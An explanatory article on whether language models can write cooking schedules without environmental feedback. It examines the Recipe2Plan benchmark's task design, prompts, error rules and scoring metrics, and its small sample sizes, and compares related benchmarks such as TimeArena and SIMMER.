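# Can language models plan action schedules without feedback from the environment?

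## What does it mean to plan a schedule without feedback?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out which actions will lead from the present situation to a goal before carrying them out. For decades, specialised search programs did this. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model writes out the steps.

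Many tasks consist of several jobs that overlap in time. A cook making two dishes, a technician running parallel experiments and a dispatcher moving trains across a network all have to decide which jobs to do and when to start each one. They can plan the whole timetable before anything starts, or decide it bit by bit while watching how things go. Engineers call a process open-loop if it runs without checking its own results, and closed-loop if it adjusts to them. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, while an oven with a thermostat is closed-loop because the thermostat turns the heat on and off in response to the temperature inside.

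Language models did badly in early tests of open-loop scheduling. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of cooking tasks called Recipe2Plan and found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, completed at most 3.1% of them when it had to write the whole schedule in advance. In *RECIPE2PLAN* (2025), the published version of the same work, they tested newer models that reason at length before answering. The best of these completed about 60% when the recipes' unwritten rules were stated explicitly. Interpreting these results requires knowing what a model loses without feedback, which in some tasks is very little.

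### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish open-loop from closed-loop planning in *AdaPlanner*, a method for letting language models revise their plans. The model receives a goal and a first observation, a text description of the starting state, and writes an initial plan for every step of the task. In an open-loop system, a program carries out this plan step by step, and nothing that happens along the way changes the remaining steps. In a closed-loop system, the model receives a new observation after each action and refines its decisions using all the observations and actions so far.

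*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the simulated worlds in which researchers test models, makes the same distinction. In the open-loop case, each action depends only on the initial observation, while in the closed-loop case it depends on the whole history of observations and actions. One of the survey's open-loop examples is TaskBench, where a model turns a user's request into a graph of software tools to call, without seeing what any of the tools returns.

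Closed-loop systems differ in how much of the plan they revise. Sun and colleagues call a system implicit if it keeps the initial plan and changes only the next action, and explicit if it rewrites all the remaining steps. They classify ReAct, a popular method in which the model alternates between a short thought, an action and a look at the result, as implicit. They worry that in such systems an action can work now but cause problems for a later step. This is a serious concern for timetables, since moving one job usually means moving others.

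An open-loop planner can draft a timetable, check each line against the rules in its instructions, and start over any number of times, as long as it does so before the first action. It only lacks the feedback that the environment would return during execution. Sun and colleagues describe open-loop systems as simple to run and say they take little compute, which is one reason to want them to work.

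### From a plan to a schedule

In the oldest and simplest form of automated planning, a plan is a sequence of actions. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) define it this way in their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, and list "no explicit time, no concurrency" among the assumptions behind it. Knowing the order of actions is enough for opening a door and walking through it, but not for cooking dinner. "Boil the pasta, chop the tomatoes" doesn't specify whether to start chopping when the pot goes on or when the pasta is done, and deciding that may be the main reason to plan the meal.

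A schedule gives every action a start time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, define a task as a starting state, a goal, a set of actions, a duration for each action and a set of constraints. A schedule is then a set of pairs, each made of an action and its start time. It is valid if it reaches the goal and meets every constraint. Its makespan is the latest finishing time among its actions:

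makespan = the largest value of *t*(*a*) + *d*(*a*) over all actions *a*

where *t*(*a*) is the start time of action *a* and *d*(*a*) its duration. The aim is the valid schedule with the smallest makespan. Validity has to come first, because anyone can produce a tiny makespan by starting everything at minute zero.

The most familiar constraint is a dependency, which means that one action must finish before another starts. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, if *q* depends on *p*, then *t*(*p*) + *d*(*p*) ≤ *t*(*q*). If a task had only dependencies, scheduling would be easy. Each action could start as soon as its prerequisites finished, and the makespan would equal the total duration of the longest chain of dependent actions. Zhang and colleagues use that chain to compute the correct answers to their dependency-only tasks.

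The shortcut fails with a single cook because it may require the cook to start four hands-on jobs at once. Wu and colleagues therefore sort actions into two kinds. A continuous action, such as pouring water, occupies the agent (the cook, here) until it ends. An autonomous action, such as boiling water, runs by itself once started and leaves the agent free. "Continuous" here means only that the action keeps the agent occupied, whereas Li and colleagues, like most of robotics, use "continuous action space" for actions that are exact numerical values, such as a steering angle.

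It follows that one agent can carry out only one continuous action at a time (the no-overlap rule). For any two continuous actions *p* and *q*, either *t*(*p*) + *d*(*p*) ≤ *t*(*q*) or *t*(*q*) + *d*(*q*) ≤ *t*(*p*). This makes scheduling difficult because the planner must choose which action in each pair goes first, unless a dependency already fixes the order. Ten continuous actions with no dependencies among them can be ordered in more than three million ways.

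Shared equipment works similarly. Two recipes cannot use one microwave at the same time. Two dishes can share an oven if they need the same temperature, but otherwise they must take turns.

The last kind of constraint, a time constraint, sets the latest time an action can start, whereas a dependency sets the earliest. The next action *q* must begin within some interval *w* after the previous action *p* ends, so *t*(*q*) ≤ *t*(*p*) + *d*(*p*) + *w*. Wu and colleagues give the example of pour-over coffee, in which pouring and dripping have to follow each other without delay. A cook who fills every free moment with another job will eventually miss such a deadline.

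A baked potato from Recipe2Plan has nearly all of this in it. The butter must go on within two minutes of melting, and the cook may not cut the potato before it has baked. (Five minutes would leave a real potato raw. The durations are estimates by GPT-4o, which human annotators reviewed.)

| Action | Kind | Minutes | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat the oven | autonomous | 10 | 0 | 10 |
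| Pierce the potato | continuous | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bake | autonomous | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Cut a pattern into the top | continuous | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Melt butter in the microwave | autonomous | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Pour the butter over | continuous | 1 | 25 | 26 |

The makespan is 26 minutes, compared with 29 if the cook did one thing after another. No schedule can be shorter, because preheating, baking, cutting and pouring must happen in sequence and take 26 minutes in total. To meet the limit, the microwave has to start between minutes 22 and 24. The cook is free between minutes 2 and 15, but butter melted by minute 3 would be ready 22 minutes before the potato.

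The cook may also want to make a cheese sandwich, which begins with two minutes of buttering bread. The potato and sandwich schedules are each valid alone, with piercing and buttering both starting at minute 0. Combining them breaks the no-overlap rule, so the cook has to butter the bread at minute 2 instead.

### When feedback adds nothing

The recipe determines everything in the potato table, so a cook who sees at minute 15 that the potato is done learns nothing new. Ghallab and colleagues describe the general case, in which the world changes only when the agent acts, each action has exactly one predictable outcome, and the agent knows the starting state. A planner can then work out every state that execution will pass through by applying the first action to the starting state, the second action to the result, and so on. If the durations are also known, it can do the same for a schedule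 and check each of the inequalities above before execution starts. Open-loop planning can succeed completely in such a world, and a planner that fails there already had all the information it needed.

The section *Acting with Reasoning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes acting without feedback as dead reckoning, in which the agent's model of the world is so good that it can ignore its senses. Dead reckoning usually breaks down because small errors add up. For example, a robot that works out its position from its own movements makes a small error whenever a wheel slips, and its estimate soon becomes useless.

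Ghallab and colleagues note in a footnote that determinism and a known starting state are not quite enough for an agent to infer the current state at any time, because it also needs perfect recall of the actions it has performed. This caveat matters more for language models than for the programs they had in mind. An ordinary program meets the requirement by storing its actions. A language model writing a schedule has the earlier lines as text, and at each new line it has to work out from them what is on the stove and whether the cook is free. The text contains all the information needed, but only experiments can show whether a given model uses it reliably.

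An open-loop plan can sometimes work even when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose butter takes between one and four minutes to melt and must be poured within two minutes of melting. The schedule must put the pouring at least four minutes after the microwave starts in case the butter melts slowly, but at most three minutes after in case it melts quickly, so no fixed time works. If the limit were three minutes or more, pouring at four minutes would always work. In general, when a duration can fall anywhere between *a* and *b* and the next action must start within *w* of its end, a time chosen in advance is safe only if *b* − *a* ≤ *w*.

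Ghallab and colleagues call a set of timing constraints strongly controllable if the agent can fix all its start times beforehand and meet the constraints whatever the durations turn out to be. They call it dynamically controllable if the agent can always succeed by choosing each start time based on what it has seen so far. In their example, a robot needs 30 to 50 units of time to reach a dock, a crane there needs 5 to 10 units to uncover a container, and the two must finish within 5 units of each other. If the robot takes 50 units and the crane takes 5, the crane must start at time 40 or later. If the robot takes 30 and the crane takes 10, the crane must start at time 25 or earlier. No schedule fixed in advance can cover both cases, and waiting for the robot to arrive doesn't help, because a slow crane would then finish too late. But if the crane's operator can see the robot set off on a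 last leg of 15 to 20 units, starting the crane 10 units after that moment always meets the constraint. So feedback has to arrive before the decision that depends on it.

### What feedback can supply

Feedback can supply facts missing from the description. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a simulated household agent has to put clean lettuce on a table but doesn't know where the lettuce is until an observation lists what is on one of the countertops. Recipe2Plan also omits some facts, such as which actions are continuous. If a closed-loop model tries to do two hands-on jobs at once, the environment rejects the attempt and returns a message that both are continuous. The model can then recover from its wrong guess, whereas an open-loop model has to guess right the first time.

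Feedback can also reveal unexpected events. Zhang and colleagues build a version of their kitchen tasks in which new orders arrive, goals change or equipment fails partway through. The planner must revise the rest of its schedule without changing what it has already done. A schedule written at the start cannot allow for an order that nobody has placed yet. But feedback can differ from what a model predicted even when nothing unexpected has happened. Sun and colleagues call feedback "out-of-plan" whenever it differs from the model's prediction, and their example is an agent that tries to clean lettuce without first going to a sink. The plan left out a step, and a better planner would have foreseen the problem.

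The third thing is a running record of the current state. After each successful action, Recipe2Plan's environment reports the time, which equipment is in use and at what temperature, and which autonomous actions are still running and when they will end. In a predictable world with a full description, a planner could compute all of this itself, but the record can still greatly help a planner that loses track.

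How to interpret a failure depends on which kinds of feedback a test withholds. Wu and colleagues assume that every action in Recipe2Plan happens without delay or failure, so nothing unexpected happens in their kitchen. An open-loop model still doesn't get the missing facts, the running record, or the chance to try again after the environment rejects a step. In some tests, the researchers give the model the correct rules at the start, which they call oracle constraints, and these supply most of the missing facts. The model then has what it needs to write a valid schedule, provided it can keep track of the kitchen by itself.

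## How is a model tested on schedules it must write in advance?

A model can write a whole schedule in advance only if it knows how long each action takes, and some simulated environments don't provide this information. In *TIMEARENA*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models carry out up to three cooking, household or laboratory tasks at once, choosing an action at each time step and reading the environment's reply. Some actions occupy the model and others leave it free. The model can only guess how long an action takes until it tries it, and it fails after five wrong actions in a row. Wu and colleagues kept the two kinds of action in Recipe2Plan, but added time constraints and wrote every duration into the recipes, so they can run the same tasks with or without feedback.

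### From recipes to tasks

The recipes come from MM-Res, a collection of 9,850 recipes from cooking websites in which earlier researchers had marked which steps depend on which. Wu and colleagues sampled recipes that use a microwave, an oven or a stove, and dropped those with more than 30 actions. They deleted remarks that weren't cooking steps, and either removed optional steps or made them compulsory. They also split sentences that mixed the two kinds of action, so "boil water and pour water into a cup" became an autonomous action followed by a continuous one.

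The final set has 29 recipes with an average of 13.1 actions each, of which 3.4 are autonomous. An average action takes 5.7 minutes. Each recipe has about three time constraints, which on average leave the cook 2.7 minutes between the end of one action and the latest start of the next.

Three graduate students with cooking experience labelled the actions. They marked each one as continuous or autonomous and as interruptible or non-interruptible, noted the equipment it needs, and identified the pairs of actions with a time constraint between them. The cook can stop an interruptible action, such as dicing onions, halfway and resume it later, but must do a non-interruptible one in one go without starting anything else.

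Wu and colleagues used kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The team then used the results to decide which labels to print in the recipes and which to leave for the model to infer.

| What the schedule depends on | Agreement (kappa) or origin | Does the recipe state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment an action needs | 0.86 | no |
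| Continuous or autonomous | 0.78 | no |
| Dependencies | already marked in MM-Res | no |
| Time constraints | 0.66 | yes |
| Interruptible or not | 0.50 | yes |
| Durations and time limits | GPT-4o's estimates, reviewed by the annotators | yes |

A kappa of 0.50 means that the annotators' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. They settled their differences by discussion. It seems fair to give the model those labels, since it shouldn't fail for guessing differently from three annotators who disagreed with each other. But 0.78 also leaves room for doubt, and the model has to infer some labels that a reasonable cook might dispute. In one radish dish, sautéing onions for eight minutes counts as autonomous, whereas stir-frying radish for eight minutes counts as continuous.

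A model that labels an autonomous action such as sautéing as hands-on will usually just waste some time, but if it labels a hands-on action such as stir-frying as autonomous, it will schedule another job at the same time and break the no-overlap rule.

GPT-4o estimated the durations and was also one of the models tested. This gave it little advantage, because every model reads the durations in the recipe. To check for an advantage, Wu and colleagues also had Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, estimate the durations, and got a similar distribution. This is weak evidence, because two models could produce the same overall distribution and still disagree about most individual actions.

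Each task combines two recipes. The 29 recipes could form 406 pairs, but Wu and colleagues kept 65 to limit costs and match the size of earlier work. They scheduled the pairs with a search procedure adapted from TimeArena's. When the procedure ignored the time constraints, it had to save more than 80% of the time that the autonomous actions take, which means the cook had other work to do during most of the boiling and baking. The saving also had to shrink once the constraints applied. Across the 65 tasks, it falls from 86.1% to 73.7% on average.

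The second requirement selects tasks in which a cook who always starts the next job as soon as possible will run into problems. One example is a recipe for vada, a fried Indian snack. Heating the oil takes five minutes and leaves the cook free for other work, so such a cook would heat it first. But the frying must begin within five minutes of the oil being ready, and the paste needs 24 minutes of hands-on work before it can be fried. The oil must therefore go on at minute 14 or later. In one of Wu and colleagues' closed-loop runs, GPT-4o put it on at the start.

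The 65 tasks are deliberately hard, so a model's success rate on them doesn't measure what share of ordinary two-dish dinners it could schedule. The tasks also overlap heavily. Each recipe appears in four or five tasks on average, so a model that misreads one recipe can fail several tasks.

Wu and colleagues run every task in two versions, with and without the time constraints. The version without them keeps the other rules, including the no-overlap rule, but heating the oil too early carries no penalty. GPT-4o's open-loop success rate of 3.1% comes from this easier version.

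### Writing the schedule

The open-loop procedure is based on Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method in which a model first writes a plan and then follows it. The researchers first give the model the annotators' guidelines and one example, and ask it to state the unwritten rules, namely which actions are autonomous, which actions depend on others, and what equipment each action needs. The answer is limited to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

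The researchers then add the model's answer to the recipe description, below the printed time constraints, where its guesses look much like the real rules. If the model has guessed that stir-frying is autonomous, the text it plans from will include that guess. In tests with oracle constraints, the researchers put the annotators' labels in the same place. They did this for the reasoning models, but GPT-4o and the other older models had to rely on their own guesses in the open-loop test.

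The model must then write the schedule. It is told to run autonomous actions alongside other work and is given the no-overlap rule. It only has to work out which actions the rule applies to and follow the rule throughout the schedule, which has about 26 actions in an average task.

The model first writes a rough prose plan of which jobs to do together, then lists the actions with the step number, recipe, duration and start time of each. For example, `Step(2, Baked-Potato, 5 min, 00:10:00)` means the potato bakes for five minutes from minute 10. An interruptible action can span several entries, each covering part of its duration.

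Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the most likely next token and in effect gets one attempt at each task. Answers are limited to 2,048 tokens. Each list entry takes about 20 tokens, so the list for an average task takes five or six hundred, which leaves around a thousand words for the prose plan. That is enough room to describe a schedule, but not to check every pair of actions for a clash and start again several times.

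### The demonstration

The model gets one worked demonstration before its own two recipes, which combines a baked potato and a cheese sandwich. The oven preheats for both dishes while the cook pierces the potato, butters the bread and adds the cheese. The potato bakes from minute 10, and some soup for the sandwich heats in the microwave. At minute 15 the sandwich goes into the oven and the cook starts cutting the pattern into the potato, stopping at minute 20 to serve the sandwich.

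The prose plan in the demonstration ends by melting the butter during the last minute of cutting, then serving the potato at minute 26. Wu and colleagues printed a list that doesn't match this plan in their March 2025 preprint, and corrected it in the version published that November.

| Action | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Melt the butter | 25–26 | 25–26 |
| Last minute of cutting | 26–27 | 25–26 |
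| Pour the butter over | missing | 26–27 |

The preprint's list, the model's only example of a good answer, leaves out the last step of the recipe, so the melted butter is never added to the potato. The list would therefore fail the test, which counts a task as a success only if the cook completes every action. It also runs the melting and the cutting one after the other, although the instructions tell the model to run an autonomous action like melting at the same time as a continuous one like cutting.

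The published schedule is valid and as short as possible for these two dishes. Neither dish can be out of the oven before minute 15, and the cook then still has 12 minutes of hands-on work (ten of cutting, one of pouring and one of serving the sandwich). Both versions are slightly inconsistent, because the instructions ask for durations in hours, minutes and seconds, while the demonstration uses "10 min".

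Wu and colleagues don't comment on the change, so it's unclear which list the prompts contained. Their open-loop scores for all eight older models are identical in both versions, down to the last decimal. A different prompt would almost certainly have changed some of these scores, so the team probably didn't rerun these models after correcting the list. Either the prompts contained the faulty demonstration, which may have caused some of the failures, or they contained a sound one and the preprint misprinted it.

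### Checking each action

With feedback, the model works from the same recipe descriptions, including its guesses about the unwritten rules, but chooses one action per turn. It writes a thought of up to 100 words and then a single entry in the same format. If it writes several entries, the program uses only the first. The environment either carries out the action and reports the new state of the kitchen, or rejects it and gives the reason. If nothing can start yet, the model can name a later time for its next action. The run ends when the model declares the recipes finished or the environment stops it.

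After a continuous action, the clock is at the moment the action ended, and the model can't go back and start something in the middle. The demonstration therefore splits the potato cutting into stretches of five, four and one minutes. To have the microwave running during the last minute, the cook has to stop cutting, start the microwave and resume cutting. If the recipe lists an action as non-interruptible, anything meant to run alongside it has to start beforehand.

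The environment can reject an action for twelve reasons. Five of them are slips in bookkeeping:

- naming a recipe that isn't part of the task
- naming a step that doesn't exist
- repeating a step
- choosing a start time that has already passed
- giving an action more time than it needs

The other seven concern the kitchen:

- starting an action before its prerequisite has finished
- pausing an action that the cook can't interrupt
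- using equipment that is already occupied
- using equipment at the wrong temperature
- using a container that doesn't hold enough water
- missing a time constraint
- doing two continuous actions at once

Some of these rules are stricter than a home cook would expect. For instance, one pan can occupy the whole stove, whereas in most kitchens a second pan would go on another burner.

The error message for two simultaneous continuous actions includes both steps and the reason for the error, so the model can apply the correction to the rest of the task. The message about an unfinished prerequisite can include when the prerequisite will finish, which is also the earliest time worth trying again.

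A model can revise its actions up to ten times per task, but the run ends if it attempts the same action three times. The run also ends immediately if the model breaks a time constraint, because later actions can't undo damage such as burnt oil. A closed-loop model can therefore use feedback to correct several clashing jobs and still complete the task, but it can't recover from a missed deadline. The running clock may still help it anticipate deadlines.

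### After the first invalid action

In the closed-loop test, the model replaces a rejected action before anything else happens. It can't do this with an open-loop schedule, because it has already written the remaining entries on the assumption that the rejected action would go ahead. Wu and colleagues don't say what their program does with those entries. It could stop at the first invalid action, or skip that action and try the rest.

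Whether the program stops at an invalid action or skips it doesn't affect the success rate, since the schedule has failed either way, but it can change the completion rate a lot. Suppose a model copies the published demonstration, which has 12 actions across two recipes, but has the cook butter the bread at minute 0, while piercing the potato. If the program stops at the clash, the model gets credit for only 3 of the 12 actions, which are preheating the oven for each recipe and piercing the potato. If the program skips the buttering and carries on, the model also loses credit for adding the cheese, baking the sandwich and serving it, because those need buttered bread, but it gets credit for the other 8 actions.

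One passage suggests that the program stops at the first error in a schedule. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues give models feedback on complete schedules, and they note that this feedback, unlike the step-by-step evaluation in their main tests, also covers the actions after the point of failure. But they are referring to the closed-loop tests, so the passage doesn't settle how they evaluated the open-loop schedules. Anyone comparing a new model's completion rate with theirs can check the rule in their released code. If the program does stop at the first error, GPT-4o's open-loop completion rate of 21.7% measures how early that error came, regardless of whether the rest of the schedule was sound.

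## How are success and completion measured?

Wu and colleagues use separate scores for whether a schedule works, how far it gets and how much time it saves. The same schedule can do well on one score and poorly on another, as an invented task with two short recipes shows.

| Recipe | Action | Kind | Minutes | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Boil water | autonomous | 8 | nothing |
| A | Chop | continuous | 4 | nothing |
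| A | Stir in | continuous | 3 | boiling and chopping |
| B | Preheat the oven | autonomous | 6 | nothing |
| B | Slice | continuous | 3 | nothing |
| B | Bake | autonomous | 5 | preheating and slicing |
| B | Butter | continuous | 2 | baking |

A cook who does one thing at a time needs 31 minutes, but a better schedule takes 13. The cook starts the water and the oven and begins slicing at minute 0, starts chopping at 3, briefly pauses the chopping at 6 to put the dish in the oven, stirs at 8 and butters at 11. No schedule can be shorter, because preheating, baking and buttering must happen in sequence and take 13 minutes in total.

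Suppose a model has the cook chop and slice at the same time, starting at minute 0, and changes nothing else. This schedule breaks the no-overlap rule and still takes 13 minutes. The overlap saves the cook three minutes, but the oven determines when the meal is ready.

### Success rate and completion rate

The success rate is the share of tasks in which the cook completes every action of both recipes without breaking a rule, so a single clash fails the task.

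The success rate doesn't depend on speed, so the 31-minute schedule counts as a success. In the version of Recipe2Plan without time constraints, a slow schedule like this is always available. A cook who does one thing at a time can't break the no-overlap rule, and only has to follow the dependencies and have the oven at the right temperature. A model could therefore complete every task by ignoring the request to finish quickly. GPT-4o's 3.1% success rate measures how often it wrote a valid schedule while trying to save time, which is harder than writing a valid schedule of any length.

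The completion rate is the share of a task's actions that the cook carried out validly, averaged over the tasks. It gives partial credit, and the amount depends on whether the program stops at an invalid action or skips it. Suppose the model lists the overlapping schedule in the order boil, preheat, chop, slice, bake, stir, butter. The program rejects the slicing because it clashes with the chopping. If execution stops there, 3 of the 7 actions count, or 43%. If the program skips the slicing and continues, the baking and buttering also fail because they need sliced food, but the stirring works, so 4 of the 7 count, or 57%.

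Even the order of the list can matter. Four actions start at minute 0, and a model can write them in any order, which affects the score if the program processes entries as written. If the model lists chopping first and slicing second, a program that stops at the first error counts only 1 of the 7 actions as completed. If the model lists slicing before chopping, a program that skips errors rejects the chopping, and the cook loses only the chopping and the stirring, for a completion rate of 5 in 7. The same timetable can score anywhere from 14% to 71%, depending on the order of its entries and how the program handles errors.

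In TimeArena, Zhang and colleagues also weighted each action in this score by its duration. With that weighting, the 4 actions out of 7 would count as 21 minutes out of 31, or 68%. Completion rates from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same weighting and the same rule for errors.

### Efficiency

To measure how well a schedule uses the cook's time, Wu and colleagues compare the time it saves with the time it could have saved:

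efficiency = *T*save / *T*auto

Here *T*save is the total duration of the completed actions minus the time the schedule took, and *T*auto is the total duration of the autonomous actions among them. The 13-minute schedule completes 31 minutes of actions, so it saves 18 minutes. The autonomous actions take 19 minutes, so the schedule's efficiency is 18/19, or about 95%.

Dividing by *T*auto makes sense because the cook can save time only while something runs by itself. Every minute of a valid schedule is either hands-on work or waiting, so the time saved equals the autonomous time minus the waiting. Efficiency is 100% if the cook never waits and 0% if the cook does one thing at a time, waiting for each step to finish. In the 13-minute schedule, the cook waits only from minute 7 to minute 8, so efficiency is 18/19.

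Wu and colleagues developed this measure from TimeArena's completion speed, which divides the percentage of progress by the minutes taken. They objected that completion speed is a percentage per minute with no natural maximum, and that it favours recipes with a lot of autonomous time. With perfect planning, the invented task reaches 7.7% per minute, while a task with 31 minutes of purely hands-on work reaches only 3.2%.

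A run that fails early can score higher on efficiency than one that finishes. Suppose the cook follows the 13-minute schedule and the run breaks off at minute 7, when the chopping ends. The cook has completed the preheating, slicing and chopping, which is 13 minutes of work in 7 minutes. That saves 6 minutes, the full length of the only autonomous action completed, so the efficiency is 100%. The run ended just before the cook would have started waiting for the water. Wu and colleagues give a similar example, in which an abandoned run scores 100% and the best complete schedule scores 87.5%.

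They correct for this by dividing by the efficiency of a reference plan, cut to the same progress:

relative efficiency = efficiency of the model's schedule / efficiency of the reference plan

If a model completes five steps, its efficiency is compared with that of the first five steps of the reference. With the 13-minute schedule as the reference, the first three completed actions have an efficiency of 100%, the same as the run that broke off after three actions. That run therefore gets a relative efficiency of 100% and has no advantage over a complete run.

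### The combined score

Wu and colleagues combine the two aims in a multitasking score. For each task, the score equals the relative efficiency if the schedule succeeds and zero if it fails, and they average it over all tasks. The overlapping schedule gets zero because it is invalid, and the 31-minute schedule gets zero because it saves no time.

Dividing the combined score by the success rate gives a model's average relative efficiency on the tasks it completed. GPT-4o's open-loop schedules have a combined score of 1.4% and a success rate of 3.1%, which gives about 45%. Its two valid schedules together saved less than half as much time as the reference plans would have.

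The same arithmetic shows that cutting the reference plan short doesn't fully remove the advantage of failing early. In the closed-loop test with time constraints, GPT-4o had a relative efficiency of 109.5%, a success rate of 21.5% and a combined score of 20.5%. Its relative efficiency on the 14 tasks it completed therefore averaged about 95%, slightly slower than the reference. If the 109.5% is an average over all 65 tasks, the 51 failed runs must have averaged about 113%, which made GPT-4o look faster than the reference overall.

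This probably happens because the first steps of the two plans differ. A reference plan that respects the time constraints must delay some actions, such as heating the oil for the vada. A model that starts everything at once saves more time at first, but its run ends when it misses the deadline. Wu and colleagues also read these scores as a sign that models put speed ahead of feasibility.

### The reference plan

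Wu and colleagues get the reference from the same search procedure they used to select the tasks. The procedure first orders the actions by priority. Autonomous actions go ahead of continuous ones, longest first, and each action's prerequisites go just before it. For the invented task, the order is boil, preheat, slice, bake, chop, stir, butter. Putting long autonomous actions early gives the cook the most time to do other things while they run.

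The search then goes down the list, schedules the first action that breaks no rule, and repeats this with the remaining actions. If it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier choice and tries the next action on the list. It accepts the first complete schedule it finds, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best one. They chose a quick method because actions can start at any moment and be split into pieces of any length, so there are very many possible schedules.

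The procedure as printed seems to schedule only whole actions, without pauses. If it can start an action only when the cook is between jobs, the dish in the invented task goes into the oven at minute 7, after the chopping, instead of minute 6. The meal is then ready at minute 14, with an efficiency of 17/19. Against this reference, the 13-minute schedule has a relative efficiency of 18/17, or 106%.

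Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. With time constraints, GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model, had a success rate of 40.0% and a combined score of 45.3%, so its relative efficiency on the tasks it completed was about 113%. These schedules were complete, so stopping early can't explain the score, and GPT-5 must have found faster schedules than the search did. A good planner can therefore beat the heuristic's baseline score of 100%.

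The printed procedure also leaves out the time the cook spends waiting. It adds up the durations of the continuous actions, which would give every task an efficiency of exactly 100%. Wu and colleagues report an average of 86.1% for the reference plans without time constraints, so the program they ran must have counted the waiting.

### Stricter measures

A slow schedule can still count as a success in Recipe2Plan. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang and colleagues) uses a stricter measure called plan accuracy, which counts a schedule as correct only if it is valid and has the optimal makespan. It also reports makespan accuracy, which only checks whether the total time is right. The four schedules for the invented task show how these measures differ. The combined scores use the 14-minute schedule as the reference.

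| Schedule | Makespan | Success | Combined score | Makespan accuracy | Plan accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thing at a time | 31 | yes | 0% | no | no |
| No pause in the chopping | 14 | yes | 100% | no | no |
| Pause at minute 6 | 13 | yes | 106% | yes | yes |
| Chop and slice together | 13 | no | 0% | yes | no |

The last row shows why checking the makespan alone is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues had models translate tasks into a formal planning language for a solver, 45% of the resulting schedules had the right makespan but only 5% were correct plans, mostly because the translations left out dependencies or goals.

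Plan accuracy also has drawbacks. It requires knowing the optimal makespan, which Wu and colleagues don't have for their tasks, and a schedule that is one minute too long counts as a failure. A plan accuracy of 40% is therefore usually more impressive than a success rate of 40%.

All of these measures count a schedule as valid if it obeys the rules the benchmark's designers wrote down. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) look for faults that spoil a plan's result without stopping it from running. In their main example, a robot slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Each action is possible, so an ordinary simulator reports no error, but the salad is contaminated. They call these latent failures, as opposed to immediate failures such as trying to chop with no knife in hand.

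SIMMER has 100 cooking tasks, and a model must write the whole plan for each in advance, averaging about 27 actions. The actions run in sequence and have no start times, so SIMMER doesn't test scheduling. A program carries out the plan and tracks each object's state, including contamination that spreads by contact. At the end, it checks for food that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on.

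The program handles errors in a third way, recording an immediate failure when an action's preconditions don't hold but carrying out the action anyway. For the overlapping schedule above, it would record one failure for the slicing and let the baking and buttering go ahead, whereas a program that skips invalid actions would reject all three. SIMMER's count of failures per plan is therefore closer to the number of separate mistakes.

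Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote failure-free plans for 17 of the 100 tasks, and GPT-5.4 for 13. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans had at least one latent failure. When GPT-5.4 received feedback after every step, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and only 10% of its plans were failure-free. Lu and colleagues suggest that replanning adds actions, which create more chances for latent failures.

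SIMMER's standards are partly a matter of opinion. For example, it treats eggs as dirty, so a plan should wash them before cracking them, which many home cooks never do. In another test, Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to predict the effects of each step and check it for hazards before writing it down, and the share of faultless plans rose to 54%. But this prompt named several of the hazards that the program checks for, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. The model also ran at high reasoning effort instead of the low effort used in the original test. The extra reasoning and the named hazards may each explain some of the improvement.

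When the parts of the prompt were tested separately, tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged. The hazard checks halved latent failures. Many latent failures therefore probably happened because the model hadn't considered safety standards, rather than because it had lost track of the kitchen.

### How much can 65 tasks show?

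Recipe2Plan has 65 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 percentage points of the success rate. GPT-4o's open-loop success rate of 3.1% means it completed two tasks, and its 1.5% with time constraints means it completed one. The other seven older models completed one task or none in each version. GPT-4o could easily have completed none or four of a different 65 tasks chosen in the same way.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range for the true success rate, which is the rate a model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If researchers repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual method assumes that averages follow a bell curve. For 2 successes in 65 tasks, it gives a 95% interval of −1.1% to 7.3%, although a success rate can't be negative.

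Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable for small benchmarks in general. They simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. If a model fails every question, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if there were no uncertainty.

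Two recommended ways to calculate the uncertainty in a success rate are the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, and a Bayesian method that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For GPT-4o's 2 successes in 65 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 10.5%, and the Bayesian one is almost the same. GPT-4o's true success rate on such tasks could therefore be one in a hundred or one in ten. Even a model that completes none of the 65 could have a true rate of nearly 5%, so the open-loop test can't rank the eight older models against each other.

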